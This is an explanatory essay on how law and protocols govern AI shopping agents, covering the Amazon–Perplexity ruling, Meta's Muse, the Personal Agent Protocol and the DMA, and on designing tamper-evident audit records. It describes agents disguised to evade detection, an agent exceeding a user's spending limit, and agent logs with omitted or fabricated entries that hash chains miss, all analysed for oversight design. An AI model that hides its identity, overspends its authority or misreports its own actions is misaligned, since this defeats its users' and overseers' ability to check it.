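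On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained there. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's injunction before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August.

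### Who "accesses" a website?

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the chief American law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on the meaning of "accessed".

Suppose Marta asks Comet to buy a kettle. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the steps, which look roughly like this:

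```
Comet, on Marta's laptop:    fetches the page from Amazon
The Assistant, in Comet:     sends a screenshot and her request
                             to Perplexity
Perplexity's server:         replies "click the second kettle"
The Assistant, in Comet:     clicks it
```

Only the browser on Marta's laptop exchanges data with Amazon. The judges took much of this description from a brief by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and several other organisations, and found it consistent with what both companies had told them.

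The judges concluded that Perplexity's own computers did not communicate with Amazon's. They also rejected the idea that Perplexity was using the Assistant as its instrument to get in, because the law punishes a person who gains access, and in their view that person was the user. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason.

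Two other considerations supported this reading. First, the Act creates crimes as well as grounds for a lawsuit, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the judges worried about exposing Comet's users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Second, Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

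The EFF considers the decision right both legally and technically. It is a persuasive reading of an anti-hacking law but an odd way to decide which agents may use an online shop, because it depends on where the software runs. JOLT Digest, a publication of a Harvard law journal, points out that agents are moving from users' own computers to AI companies' servers. If Marta's agent fetched Amazon's page from such a server, the company might be the one "accessing" Amazon, even though she had given the same instruction and bought the same kettle. Amazon would have the same worries about fraud and stolen passwords in either case, perhaps more so if the agent ran on Marta's laptop, where only she could watch it.

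Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider. According to a summary by the legal news service MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong and should set the terms on which agents enter their sites. The court refused the petition on 10 September.

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling makes it unlikely that Perplexity broke hacking law, but it does not oblige Amazon to serve Perplexity's users. The judges limited their holding to the meaning of "access" and to how Comet worked on the evidence before them. Wilson Sonsini notes that Amazon might still sue over interference with its property or its contracts, or under the copyright law that forbids circumventing technical locks. Rijo therefore goes too far in writing that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

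Amazon can also rely on its contract with its customers, since the judges said in a footnote that it could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Marta more clearly than they bind Perplexity, so Amazon could close her account for using an agent. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, thinks this leaves courts with a hard choice. Enforcing every such term may put ordinary people in breach of contracts they have never read, but enforcing none would deprive shops of a power they need against hostile software.

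On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation matters because the August ruling depended on an account of what those servers did. The case is now back before the trial court and remains undecided.

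The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta had declined. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

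Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, that it copied account data, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had already written that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because Meta keeps them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both descriptions could be accurate. Even if Muse's language model never sees Marta's password, Meta still has it, and somebody who broke into the storage might get it too.

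Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Since 2021, California has prohibited delivery platforms from taking orders for a restaurant that has not agreed. But in January 2026, independent retailers complained that Amazon itself had offered their products through Buy For Me without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out, though this left retailers to find out for themselves that they had a choice.

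### A published way to sign in

Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol on 6 October 2026, about two weeks after the Muse block. They are developing it with companies including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (poppy.md, 2026), an independent site that follows the project, dates the first public draft, version 0.1, to 9 October.

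The Personal Agent Protocol's own site describes the present situation as all or nothing. Either a company blocks an agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do whatever the customer can. The site uses a hotel to illustrate what could lie between:

| What the agent may do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The hotel blocks all agents |
| Search for rooms | None, so any agent may do it |
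| See the guest's reservations | The guest has signed in |
| Book a room | The guest approves |
| Everything the guest can do | The agent acts as the guest |

If the Aurora adopted the protocol, it would publish a small file on its web domain, much like an Agent Card. The file would show Marta's agent how to sign in and which routes the hotel offers:

```
Discovery file (simplified)
  sign-in:   on the hotel's own page
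  routes:    website; booking system; hotel's agent
```

The agent could ask about rooms without signing in. If it needed Marta's account, she would normally sign in on the hotel's own page. The protocol uses OAuth, an established standard in which a website gives an application a temporary pass, called a token, to use in place of the user's password. Marta would choose whether the token let her agent only read her account or also make changes. If her agent began on the website and then moved to the hotel's agent, it could continue the same session.

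This would answer Amazon's complaint about passwords fairly well, at least when customers sign in on the company's page. The draft also allows an agent to use credentials that the customer has already set up with it, and those still need safe storage. Draft 0.1 offers no permissions finer than reading and writing, so Marta would still need something like AP2's mandates to let her agent spend up to 150 euros on one room.

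Marta can limit what her agent does, but the hotel decides what any agent may do. It can leave out the file, or it can adopt the protocol and only let agents search for rooms. Amazon could implement the full specification and keep refusing Muse. Telephone customers needed both a standard jack and a rule requiring AT&T to accept what they plugged into it. The Personal Agent Protocol standardizes the connection, as the jack did, but doesn't require businesses to accept agents.

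Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that Stripe and Shopify already support a rival protocol run by Visa. Mark Neely, a business adviser in Sydney, predicts in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026) that whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions or watches the sessions will make money from a standard that is itself free. He gives no figures, but his point about defaults is plausible because most people will accept whatever permissions their agent's maker recommends. A company that saw sessions at many hotels would also learn things about demand that no single hotel knows, and it could use them to set prices or sell advertising.

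### Europe's duties to connect

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 imposes special duties on companies it calls gatekeepers. A company normally becomes one only if it earns or is worth many billions of euros and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so these duties would not apply to the Aurora. Two of them come close to what an agent company might want.

Article 7 requires Meta to let competing services exchange messages with WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger if they ask. The duty has covered texts and files sent between two people since March 2024 and group chats since 2025, and it is due to cover calls in 2027. Meta has to publish its terms, and it normally has three months to make the connection after a reasonable request.

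Security specialists had feared that connecting two encrypted services would require someone to decrypt messages in transit. The DMA therefore requires the gatekeeper to preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption. Meta asked other services to use the Signal protocol, the published encryption method WhatsApp already used, or to show that their own method was as secure.

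Encryption does not control what happens to a message after delivery. Meta warned that it could not promise WhatsApp's usual protection for these chats because it did not control the app at the other end. Similarly, a hotel can encrypt the offers it sends to Marta's agent and still not know what the agent's maker does with them.

Few competitors wanted the connection. By November 2025, twenty months after the duty began, Meta had announced only two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, both small. Signal and Threema, which compete on privacy, had declined because they did not want to lower their standards or share user data with Meta. Most Europeans who wanted to reach someone on WhatsApp could also install it for free. The result resembles what the FCC found with AOL's messaging service, and it suggests that a duty to connect achieves little when customers can easily use both networks. It is weaker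 evidence about shopping agents, because their makers plainly want to connect.

**Android.** A phone assistant needs abilities that ordinary apps lack, such as waking at a spoken phrase, reading the screen and operating other apps. Google makes both Android and Gemini, which competes with other companies' assistants. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give competitors free and effective access to the operating-system features that its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google had to do for rival AI services. Its decision of 16 July lists the features, sets deadlines and provides for safeguards.

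Google had objected at the outset that more rules would compromise privacy, security and innovation, and that competitors' grievances were often behind them. The security concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can read a phone's screen can read a bank balance and is open to prompt injection. But Gemini reads the same screens and is open to the same kind of attack. A safeguard such as asking the owner to confirm every payment would make sense for both.

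The Commission answers such objections first by citing the DMA, which lets Google take measures to protect the integrity of Android only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and requires Google to justify them. This puts the burden of proof on the gatekeeper, whereas AT&T's tariff had put it on the newcomer.

An equal-access rule also gives a gatekeeper a reason to withhold a new feature from everyone. In 2024 Apple withheld iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, from its European customers and blamed the DMA's interoperability requirements. The decision may have been partly a bargaining tactic, but those customers still went without the feature.

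The Android duty helps Marta's agent only on her phone. The agent might open a shop's app and press the buttons for her, but the shop could still detect and block it. The Commission has also designated Amazon's marketplace as a gatekeeper, and Article 6(9) gives customers a right to continuous access to the data they generate there, either directly or through a company they authorise. Marta could use that right to let an agent see what she has bought, but not to let it buy anything.

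### What a right of access would protect

The argument from user choice is that Marta should be able to shop through any software she likes, just as she can already choose her browser. She has an account and a payment card, and if she may buy the kettle herself, it is not obvious why the shop should care whether she or her agent places the order. To justify refusing the agent, the shop has to identify a harm that the agent causes and Marta would not.

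A stronger argument concerns businesses that run their own agent. Meta is a good example, though with Muse it takes the other side of the dispute. It changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots from January 2026, while keeping its own chatbot, Meta AI. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and the Commission opened an investigation. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to answer their customers. That may be so, but a company that runs a competing chatbot has an incentive to exaggerate the strain.

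Refusing to deal with agents also encourages developers to disguise them. Personal Agent Protocol complains on its site that companies work to detect agents while agents work to avoid detection. A shop cannot count on keeping out agents that can use an ordinary website. If honest agents get blocked and disguised ones get through, developers who want satisfied customers will disguise theirs. The shop then loses information it needs to tell fraudulent agents from useful ones.

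### Reasons to refuse

The shop's most serious worry is fraud. A thief with a thousand stolen accounts could have agents empty them all in an afternoon. Even a legitimate agent may order the wrong thing, and the shop may then have to take back the goods and refund the money. Signed mandates would help settle who authorised what, but only at shops that use them.

Concern about agents using customers' passwords is a better reason for a business to set conditions on agents than to refuse them. A shop that lets agents sign in with a token can reasonably reject any agent that asks customers for their passwords, but a shop that offers no such method is partly responsible when agents ask for them.

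Server load could become a real cost for businesses because agents make it almost free to ask for quotes. Suppose 10,000 travellers each want a room in Lisbon. If each traveller's agent asks three hotels for a quote, the hotels answer 30,000 requests to sell 10,000 rooms. If each agent asks 200 hotels, they answer two million requests to sell the same number of rooms. A hotel whose own agent runs on a language model pays for each reply. Airlines had a similar problem with travel websites and often limit or charge for searches that greatly outnumber bookings. Hotels could do the same, so server load is again a reason for a condition rather than a ban.

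For scarce goods, a ban on agents may be sensible, because allowing them would reward whoever had the fastest one. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab seats at popular concerts. In 2016, Congress outlawed the use of software to get around a ticket site's purchase limits.

Losing the customer relationship is a different kind of harm. Amazon told reporters that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Neely says a business could end up merely delivering orders while the agent's maker keeps the customer. That would hurt the business, but shops have no general right to have customers look at their advertisements. Marta can ignore the sponsored kettles, and it is hard to see why her software should not ignore them for her.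 Sellers who now pay for those advertisements might charge less without them, but Amazon might raise its fees to recover the lost revenue, so shoppers would not necessarily keep the saving.

The agent's maker could itself become a gatekeeper. If most travellers used one company's agent, the Aurora would depend on that company as it now depends on booking platforms, and a law that forced the hotel to accept the agent would have added to the company's power. A duty on businesses to accept agents therefore fits this market poorly, because some agent makers, such as Meta, are larger than the businesses they deal with and hardly need protection from a forty-room hotel.

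Most businesses are also not bottlenecks the way AT&T's local lines were. If the Aurora turns Marta's agent away, the agent can try the hotel next door faster than she could. Amazon is a harder case because it is so large and some sellers offer their goods nowhere else. But an agent can search Walmart and a dozen smaller shops at once, which makes Amazon easier to avoid than it is for someone shopping by hand.

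### Equal treatment for agents that identify themselves

A compromise between letting businesses refuse any agent and requiring them to deal with every agent would be to let them set conditions, but make them apply those conditions equally to all agents, including their own. In return, an agent would have to prove which company runs it. A business could still require secure sign-in, limit the number of requests, and exclude an agent for evidence of fraud.

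European banks already follow a rule much like this one. Since 2018, EU payment law has required them to let licensed companies see a customer's account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees. Many such companies used to log in with their customers' passwords, but they now have to identify themselves to the bank. The bank must treat their payment orders like the customer's own unless it has an objective reason not to. A bank that suspects fraud can refuse, but it has to tell its regulator why.

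The banking rule shows that a law can replace borrowed passwords with identified access, but also that a reluctant business can comply badly. In 2020 the European Banking Authority had to list practices it considered obstacles, such as making customers authenticate more often than necessary. The rule also had two advantages that shopping lacks. The companies seeking access hold licences that a bank can check in an official register, but no authority licenses shopping agents. And Marta's money is only at her bank, while she can buy a kettle almost anywhere.

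The three approaches would lead to different results in some ordinary cases:

| Case | Free refusal | General duty | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon runs its own shopping agent and blocks Muse | Allowed | Amazon must admit Muse if it is safe | Amazon must admit Muse on the terms it gives its own agent, once Muse identifies itself |
| The Aurora accepts a travel platform's agent but not Marta's | Allowed | The hotel must deal with Marta's agent | The hotel must deal with it or give an objective reason |
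| A small shop accepts no agents | Allowed | The shop must accept them, and perhaps pay for new software | Allowed |
| A concert promoter bars all buying agents | Allowed | Allowed only with a special exception | Allowed |

Equal treatment gives the more sensible result for the small shop and the promoter, and it removes the main reason for an agent to hide. Perplexity refused a label that would have gotten its agent blocked, but under this rule the same label would have given the agent access.

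The Amazon case depends on what counts as the company's "own agent". Amazon could argue that Rufus is part of the shop, like an assistant behind the counter, rather than a visitor given better treatment. If a court agreed, Amazon could exclude all outside agents equally and satisfy the rule. If the court disagreed, a hotel with a simple chatbot on its website might have to admit every agent. A size threshold like the DMA's would avoid that. It would also leave the Aurora free to favour the travel platform's agent, but that is a smaller harm as long as Marta can choose other hotels.

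Fees are another way around the rule. Amazon could charge every agent, including its own, two dollars an order. Perplexity would have to pay the fee, while Rufus's payments would only move money from one Amazon department to another. A regulator would have to check whether the fee reflected a real cost, and the American experience with leased telephone lines suggests that such disputes can last for years. The simplest version of the rule would let large platforms charge agents only for excessive searching, and not for ordinary purchases, on which the platforms already earn a margin.

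Identification can also harm the customer. A hotel that knows which company's agent is asking may guess that its users are rich or in a hurry, and start at 180 euros instead of 165. A ban on unequal admission would achieve little if it allowed this. But the Aurora's agent negotiates every price, so two customers may pay different amounts because one agent bargained better. Marta could not tell from her own booking whether this or the hotel's guess about her explained the price. Somebody would have to compare the hotel's offers to many agents for similar rooms on similar dates, including offers that led to no sale.

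## What records would an audit need, and who should see them?

Records of what agents offered and accepted would also help to settle a dispute over a single booking. Suppose the Aurora does not use payment mandates and bills a card that Marta saved in her hotel account. She finds a charge of 165 euros and says she told her agent to pay no more than 150. The hotel says that her agent accepted 165 euros and that she had authorised it to book. Both may be right, in which case the fault lies with the agent.

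### What the record has to contain

Six kinds of information would settle most disputes like this one:

| Field | Entry for Marta's booking | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Marta's account, the company that runs her agent, the Aurora | Who dealt with whom, and for whom? |
| Authority given | One double room, at most 150 euros | Did Marta allow a price of 165? |
| Messages | Every offer and reply | Did the agent accept, or did the hotel misread it? |
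| Terms accepted | 165 euros, breakfast included | What did the two sides agree? |
| Time | Limit set at 13:40, offer accepted at 14:05 | Did the authority come first, and was it still valid? |
| Software version | The model, its instructions and its spending check | Can an engineer reproduce the fault? |

If Marta's limit was 150 and the agent accepted 165, the agent overspent. If she had raised the limit to 170 that morning and forgotten, it stayed within her limit. If the agent never accepted 165, the hotel charged her without an agreement. The record would show which of these happened, but not who has to pay. A court might hold Marta to the price her agent accepted and leave her to recover the extra 15 euros from the agent's maker.

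An audit record can include every required field and still omit the fact in dispute. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft from an IETF working group that lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. The fields include the action the agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A log of a hotel booking could follow the draft exactly but record only "book room", without the price.

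Zhao also distinguishes a click from an authorisation. In an invented example, an office agent emails a document to an outside address after its user apparently clicks "confirm". The agent's log contains the click, but the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, which has no record of issuing one, so the email broke the policy. The distinction would also matter if the maker of Marta's agent claimed that she had raised her limit in the chat window. If only the maker's log showed the change, she would have to trust the company she is accusing.

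Without the software version, an investigator may be unable to reproduce the fault, because the maker could have replaced the model or repaired the spending check the day after the booking. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) compared five products that developers use to track what their agents do. All five traced each run and kept old versions of the agent's prompts, but none kept an unalterable snapshot of the whole configuration, including the model, tools and policies. The paper uses this comparison to introduce its own remedy, but the gap would still make it hard to rerun Marta's booking.

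### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

The agent's maker would have a motive to alter the agent's log, since a recorded limit of 170 euros would clear the maker of blame. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by giving each entry a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which nobody can work out by hand. For a toy version, multiply the previous code by 7, add the amount in the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

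```
Original log
  1  limit set: 150     7 × 0   + 150 =   150   code 150
  2  hotel offers 165   7 × 150 + 165 = 1,215   code 218
  3  agent accepts 165  7 × 218 + 165 = 1,691   code 694

The maker changes entry 1
  1  limit set: 170     7 × 0   + 170 =   170   code 170
  2  hotel offers 165   7 × 170 + 165 = 1,355   code 358
  3  agent accepts 165  7 × 358 + 165 = 2,671   code 677
```

Changing the first entry changes every later code, so anyone who knows that the last code was originally 694 can tell that someone edited the log. The toy version is easy to cheat because a limit of 1,147 euros would produce the same codes as a limit of 150. Designers of real hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find another entry that produces the same code.

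The chain protects Marta only if somebody outside the company has the number 694. Otherwise the maker can recalculate all three codes and present a log that looks consistent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if an operator runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the operator, even if the log accepts new entries but no edits. The maker could send the last code to Marta, the hotel or a public timestamping service when the deal closes. The code would not reveal what was in the log.

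Digital signatures add proof of who wrote an entry. If the hotel signs its offer and the agent's maker signs the acceptance, neither can plausibly deny its own message later. The maker could still rewrite and re-sign its own entries, so Marta needs a signed limit or an outside copy of the code. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an IETF draft of a common format for agent logs that combines SHA-256 chains with optional signatures.

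### Missing entries

No chain or signature can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an agent makes four purchases and logs three, its log is identical to that of an agent that made only those three, and every code and signature in it is valid. Zhao proves more generally that if two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim about the agent is true in one and false in the other, no reliable test of those records can confirm the claim.

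In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28.

It is easier to disprove a claim about an agent than to confirm it. If the maker advertises that its agent never exceeds a customer's limit, one authentic purchase of 165 euros against a limit of 150 disproves the claim. Confirming it would take an independent record of every purchase. Zhao thinks that when the necessary records are missing, an auditor should report that the claim is undecidable and name the record that would have settled it.

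The services an agent contacts could provide an independent record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that every such service sign a receipt. The agent would present a token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service would encrypt the receipt with that key and post it to a public log, and the owner would later collect and decrypt it. A compromised agent could not forge these receipts because it would never hold the service's signing key.

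Figuera acknowledges that the design cannot detect collusion between a service and the company running the agent, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Marta faces a further difficulty because the hotel is her opponent. A receipt from the Aurora is good evidence against her agent's maker, but weak evidence for the Aurora's own version of events. Her bank or card company would be a better witness to the amount because it has less interest in who wins.

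### What agent protocols record

None of the main agent protocols requires a log that would settle Marta's dispute. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) assesses five of them against six requirements for groups of agents that make decisions together: membership, debate, voting, preserving minority views, referral to a human, and audit. The requirements are drawn from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and corporate governance standards. The paper grades each protocol's specification, as it stood in June 2026, as having full, partial or no support for each requirement.

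No protocol fully met any of the six. For audit, they looked for a log that reveals tampering and allows someone to reconstruct exactly how the agents reached a decision:

| Protocol | Audit support | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Partial | Sessions and structured replies from tools |
| A2A | Absent | An optional extension with reference numbers that link related messages |
| Agent Communication Protocol, from IBM | Absent | A message history with no protection against changes |
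| Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages | Absent | Nothing, although an operator may keep its own log |
| ERC-8004, a set of agent registries on a blockchain | Partial | A permanent history of what agents and their raters posted |

The difference between "partial" and "absent" is small here. The study graded MCP "partial" for its session data and structured replies but IBM's protocol "absent" despite its message history, and neither protects its data from tampering. The finding that no protocol in the study defines its own tamper-evident log is more dependable. ERC-8004 comes closest, but only because blockchains already keep such a history.

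Kang and Diponegoro list four limits of their study: protocols change quickly, the partial grades involve judgement, other traditions might suggest different requirements, and a specification does not determine what companies build on top of it. For example, Amazon's platform for running agents comes with an audit log that no agent protocol requires. Voting and minority views are also barely relevant to tasks like booking a room. The study did not include AP2, whose signed mandates and receipts would cover the authority and the final terms, but not the bargaining.

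Companies publish little about the agents they have released. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) documented 30 prominent agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no published information about testing by outsiders for 23. Most also had no documented practice of telling people or websites that they were dealing with an AI. The index covers only what companies make public, so some companies may keep excellent logs, but customers will have trouble asking for records if they cannot find out which ones exist.

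### Records the law already requires

The general duty to keep logs in the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An agent that screened job applicants would normally be covered, but one that booked hotel rooms normally would not.

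The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes to the systems and monitor how they are working. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

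Other companies have to decide for themselves which events are relevant. Zhao objects that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the article also does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt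 unless their design changes significantly.

The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to explain their systems, open them to inspection and retain relevant data. The Office may appoint independent auditors to help. But it can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not use these powers to settle Marta's bill.

Payment law would help her more. In the EU, a customer normally has 13 months to report a payment she did not authorise. If she denies authorising it, her bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and a record that somebody used her card is not necessarily enough. In the United States, banks have to keep evidence for two years that they followed the rules on electronic payments. EU consumer law also requires an online seller to confirm the contract in a form the customer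 can keep, such as an email.

These rules preserve the payment and the final terms but not the agents' messages. Marta could use data protection law to ask both companies for the personal data they hold about her, which may include the messages if the companies still have them. The same law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A rule for agent purchases would therefore have to state a retention period, and 13 months would make more sense than the AI Act's six. With a six-month period, a customer who was entitled to dispute a payment after ten months could find that the messages had already been deleted.

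### A record of every stock order

The United States has already tried to record every step of trading in a large automated market. Its Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) tracks each order for a share or listed option from the moment a broker receives it, through any changes, until it is canceled or leads to a trade.

Before the CAT, investigators had to combine data from many sources. For decades, brokers answered questionnaires known as "blue sheets". An electronic version followed in the late 1980s, and separate audit trails for some markets came later. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining them as slow and error-prone, partly because different sources often lacked a shared field for matching entries. Agent records would have the same problem if the hotel and the agent's maker used different reference numbers for one booking.

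The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, ordered the exchanges to build the CAT in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the CAT complete in July 2024. The plan had allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events.

Costs rose with the volume. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. In December 2025 the company that runs the system proposed changes that could save $55 to $73 million a year, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

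The exchanges were also supposed to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics objected that a central database would link millions of named investors to everything they traded, and that hackers might steal it. In response, the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth in 2020. In February 2025 it let them leave out the names, addresses and birth years of Americans too, and in January 2026 it allowed them to delete such data already in the system.

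Regulators can still follow a customer's orders through a code and ask the broker for the name when they need it, often through the electronic blue sheets that the CAT might have replaced. Asking the broker is slower, but a thief who copied the CAT would get trades without names. Agent records could be divided the same way, with offers and prices stored separately from customers' identities.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would take responsibility for the system from 29 exchanges and associations, and that Congress, not the industry, would pay for it. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data as now. The plan would repeal the 2012 rule that created the CAT, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*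 (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

The securities industry had lobbied for the change. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the industry's trade body, SIFMA, blames the present arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns. SIFMA's members would save money if taxpayers paid, but the complaint has some merit because the exchanges currently approve the budget and can pass much of the cost on to brokers.

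### What it would cost to store agents' messages

Storage alone would be cheap. As an illustration, suppose that agents conduct 10 million negotiations a day, each with 20 messages of 2 kilobytes:

```
10,000,000 negotiations × 20 messages = 200,000,000 messages a day
200,000,000 messages × 2 kilobytes    = 400 gigabytes a day
400 gigabytes × 395 days (13 months)  = 158,000 gigabytes
```

If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, 13 months of messages would cost about $3,200 a month to keep. A 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature for every message would add less than 5%. If both sides kept copies, the total would double. Agents' working notes could take up more space than the messages, since 50 kilobytes per negotiation would add 500 gigabytes a day.

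The CAT handles about 3,000 times as many events per trading day as there are messages in this example, which partly explains its budget. But much of its work is linking related events, correcting errors, answering regulators' searches and keeping intruders out. A central archive of agents' messages would need to do the same work, and its software would also have to interpret haggling in ordinary language, whereas stock orders arrive in fixed formats. It would be much cheaper for each company to keep its own messages in a common format and produce them when somebody has a reason to ask.

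### Who should see them?

Even an accurate and inexpensive record could do harm in the wrong hands. The table compares four possible audiences:

| Audience | Benefit | Loss of privacy and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Marta and the Aurora | They can settle disputes and correct mistakes | Small, if each sees only what the two sides exchanged |
| An independent auditor | The auditor can check a company's claims across many bookings | Moderate, because the auditor sees many customers' offers and the hotel's pricing |
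| A regulator | It can compare companies and punish violations | Larger, because one office may hold data on many companies and people |
| The public | Journalists and researchers may notice what officials miss | Largest, because records could expose people's travel plans and let rivals learn prices |

The two parties have the strongest claim to the records, and giving each a copy of the exchange discloses little because both have already seen it. Their private instructions need more protection. If the Aurora had to tell Marta its lowest price whenever she complained, customers would complain just to learn it. In the rare case where the hotel's instructions matter, an arbitrator could read them and tell her only the result.

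An auditor could check whether the Aurora treats agents equally. Zhao recommends fixing four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the Aurora, they might read:

```
Policy:    pricing policy, version 3: every agent gets the same
           opening price for the same room, night and hour
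Scope:     all quotes to outside agents in March
Records:   the hotel's log; copies held by the agents' makers
Rule:      two authentic quotes that differ disprove the claim
```

An audit would need the agent makers' copies of the price quotes, because a hotel that overcharged some agents could omit those quotes from its own log. The auditor would need only a code for each guest, not a name. Who hires the auditor also matters, because an auditor that depends on the hotel for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

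An auditor could answer some questions by running a test instead of reading customers' records. It could send the Aurora a hundred pairs of requests that differed only in which company's agent appeared to be asking. If agents from one company kept getting an opening price of 180 euros and the others 165, the auditor would have good evidence of unequal treatment.

A regulator can demand records from a company that refuses to cooperate, compare several companies and impose fines, which an auditor usually cannot do. It does not need a permanent feed of every negotiation to do this. The history of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) suggests that a central collection grows expensive and attracts objections to gathering data that regulators could have requested when they needed it. Continuous collection makes more sense where one company's records can be understood only alongside everyone else's.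 Hotel bookings have not yet produced an emergency comparable to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. American regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account of that crash, which is one reason they wanted the CAT.

The public could learn a lot from totals. A company that runs agents might publish how many purchases customers disputed, how many exceeded a limit, and how often it refunded the difference. But totals and averages can expose people when they cover only a few customers. If only one guest used a particular agent at the Aurora on 12 March, the average price for that agent's customers there that day is the price she paid.

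### Showing part of a record

Graded access is easier if a company can disclose one part of a record and prove it is authentic. The selective disclosure that AP2 uses for Marta's shortlist could do this for every field. To show an arbitrator the price, the company would reveal only that field, and the arbitrator would check its hash against a signed list.

A plain hash would not hide a price limit well, because anyone could hash every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, to each field before hashing it, and reveals the salt only along with the field. More advanced cryptography could prove that a price was within Marta's limit without revealing the limit.

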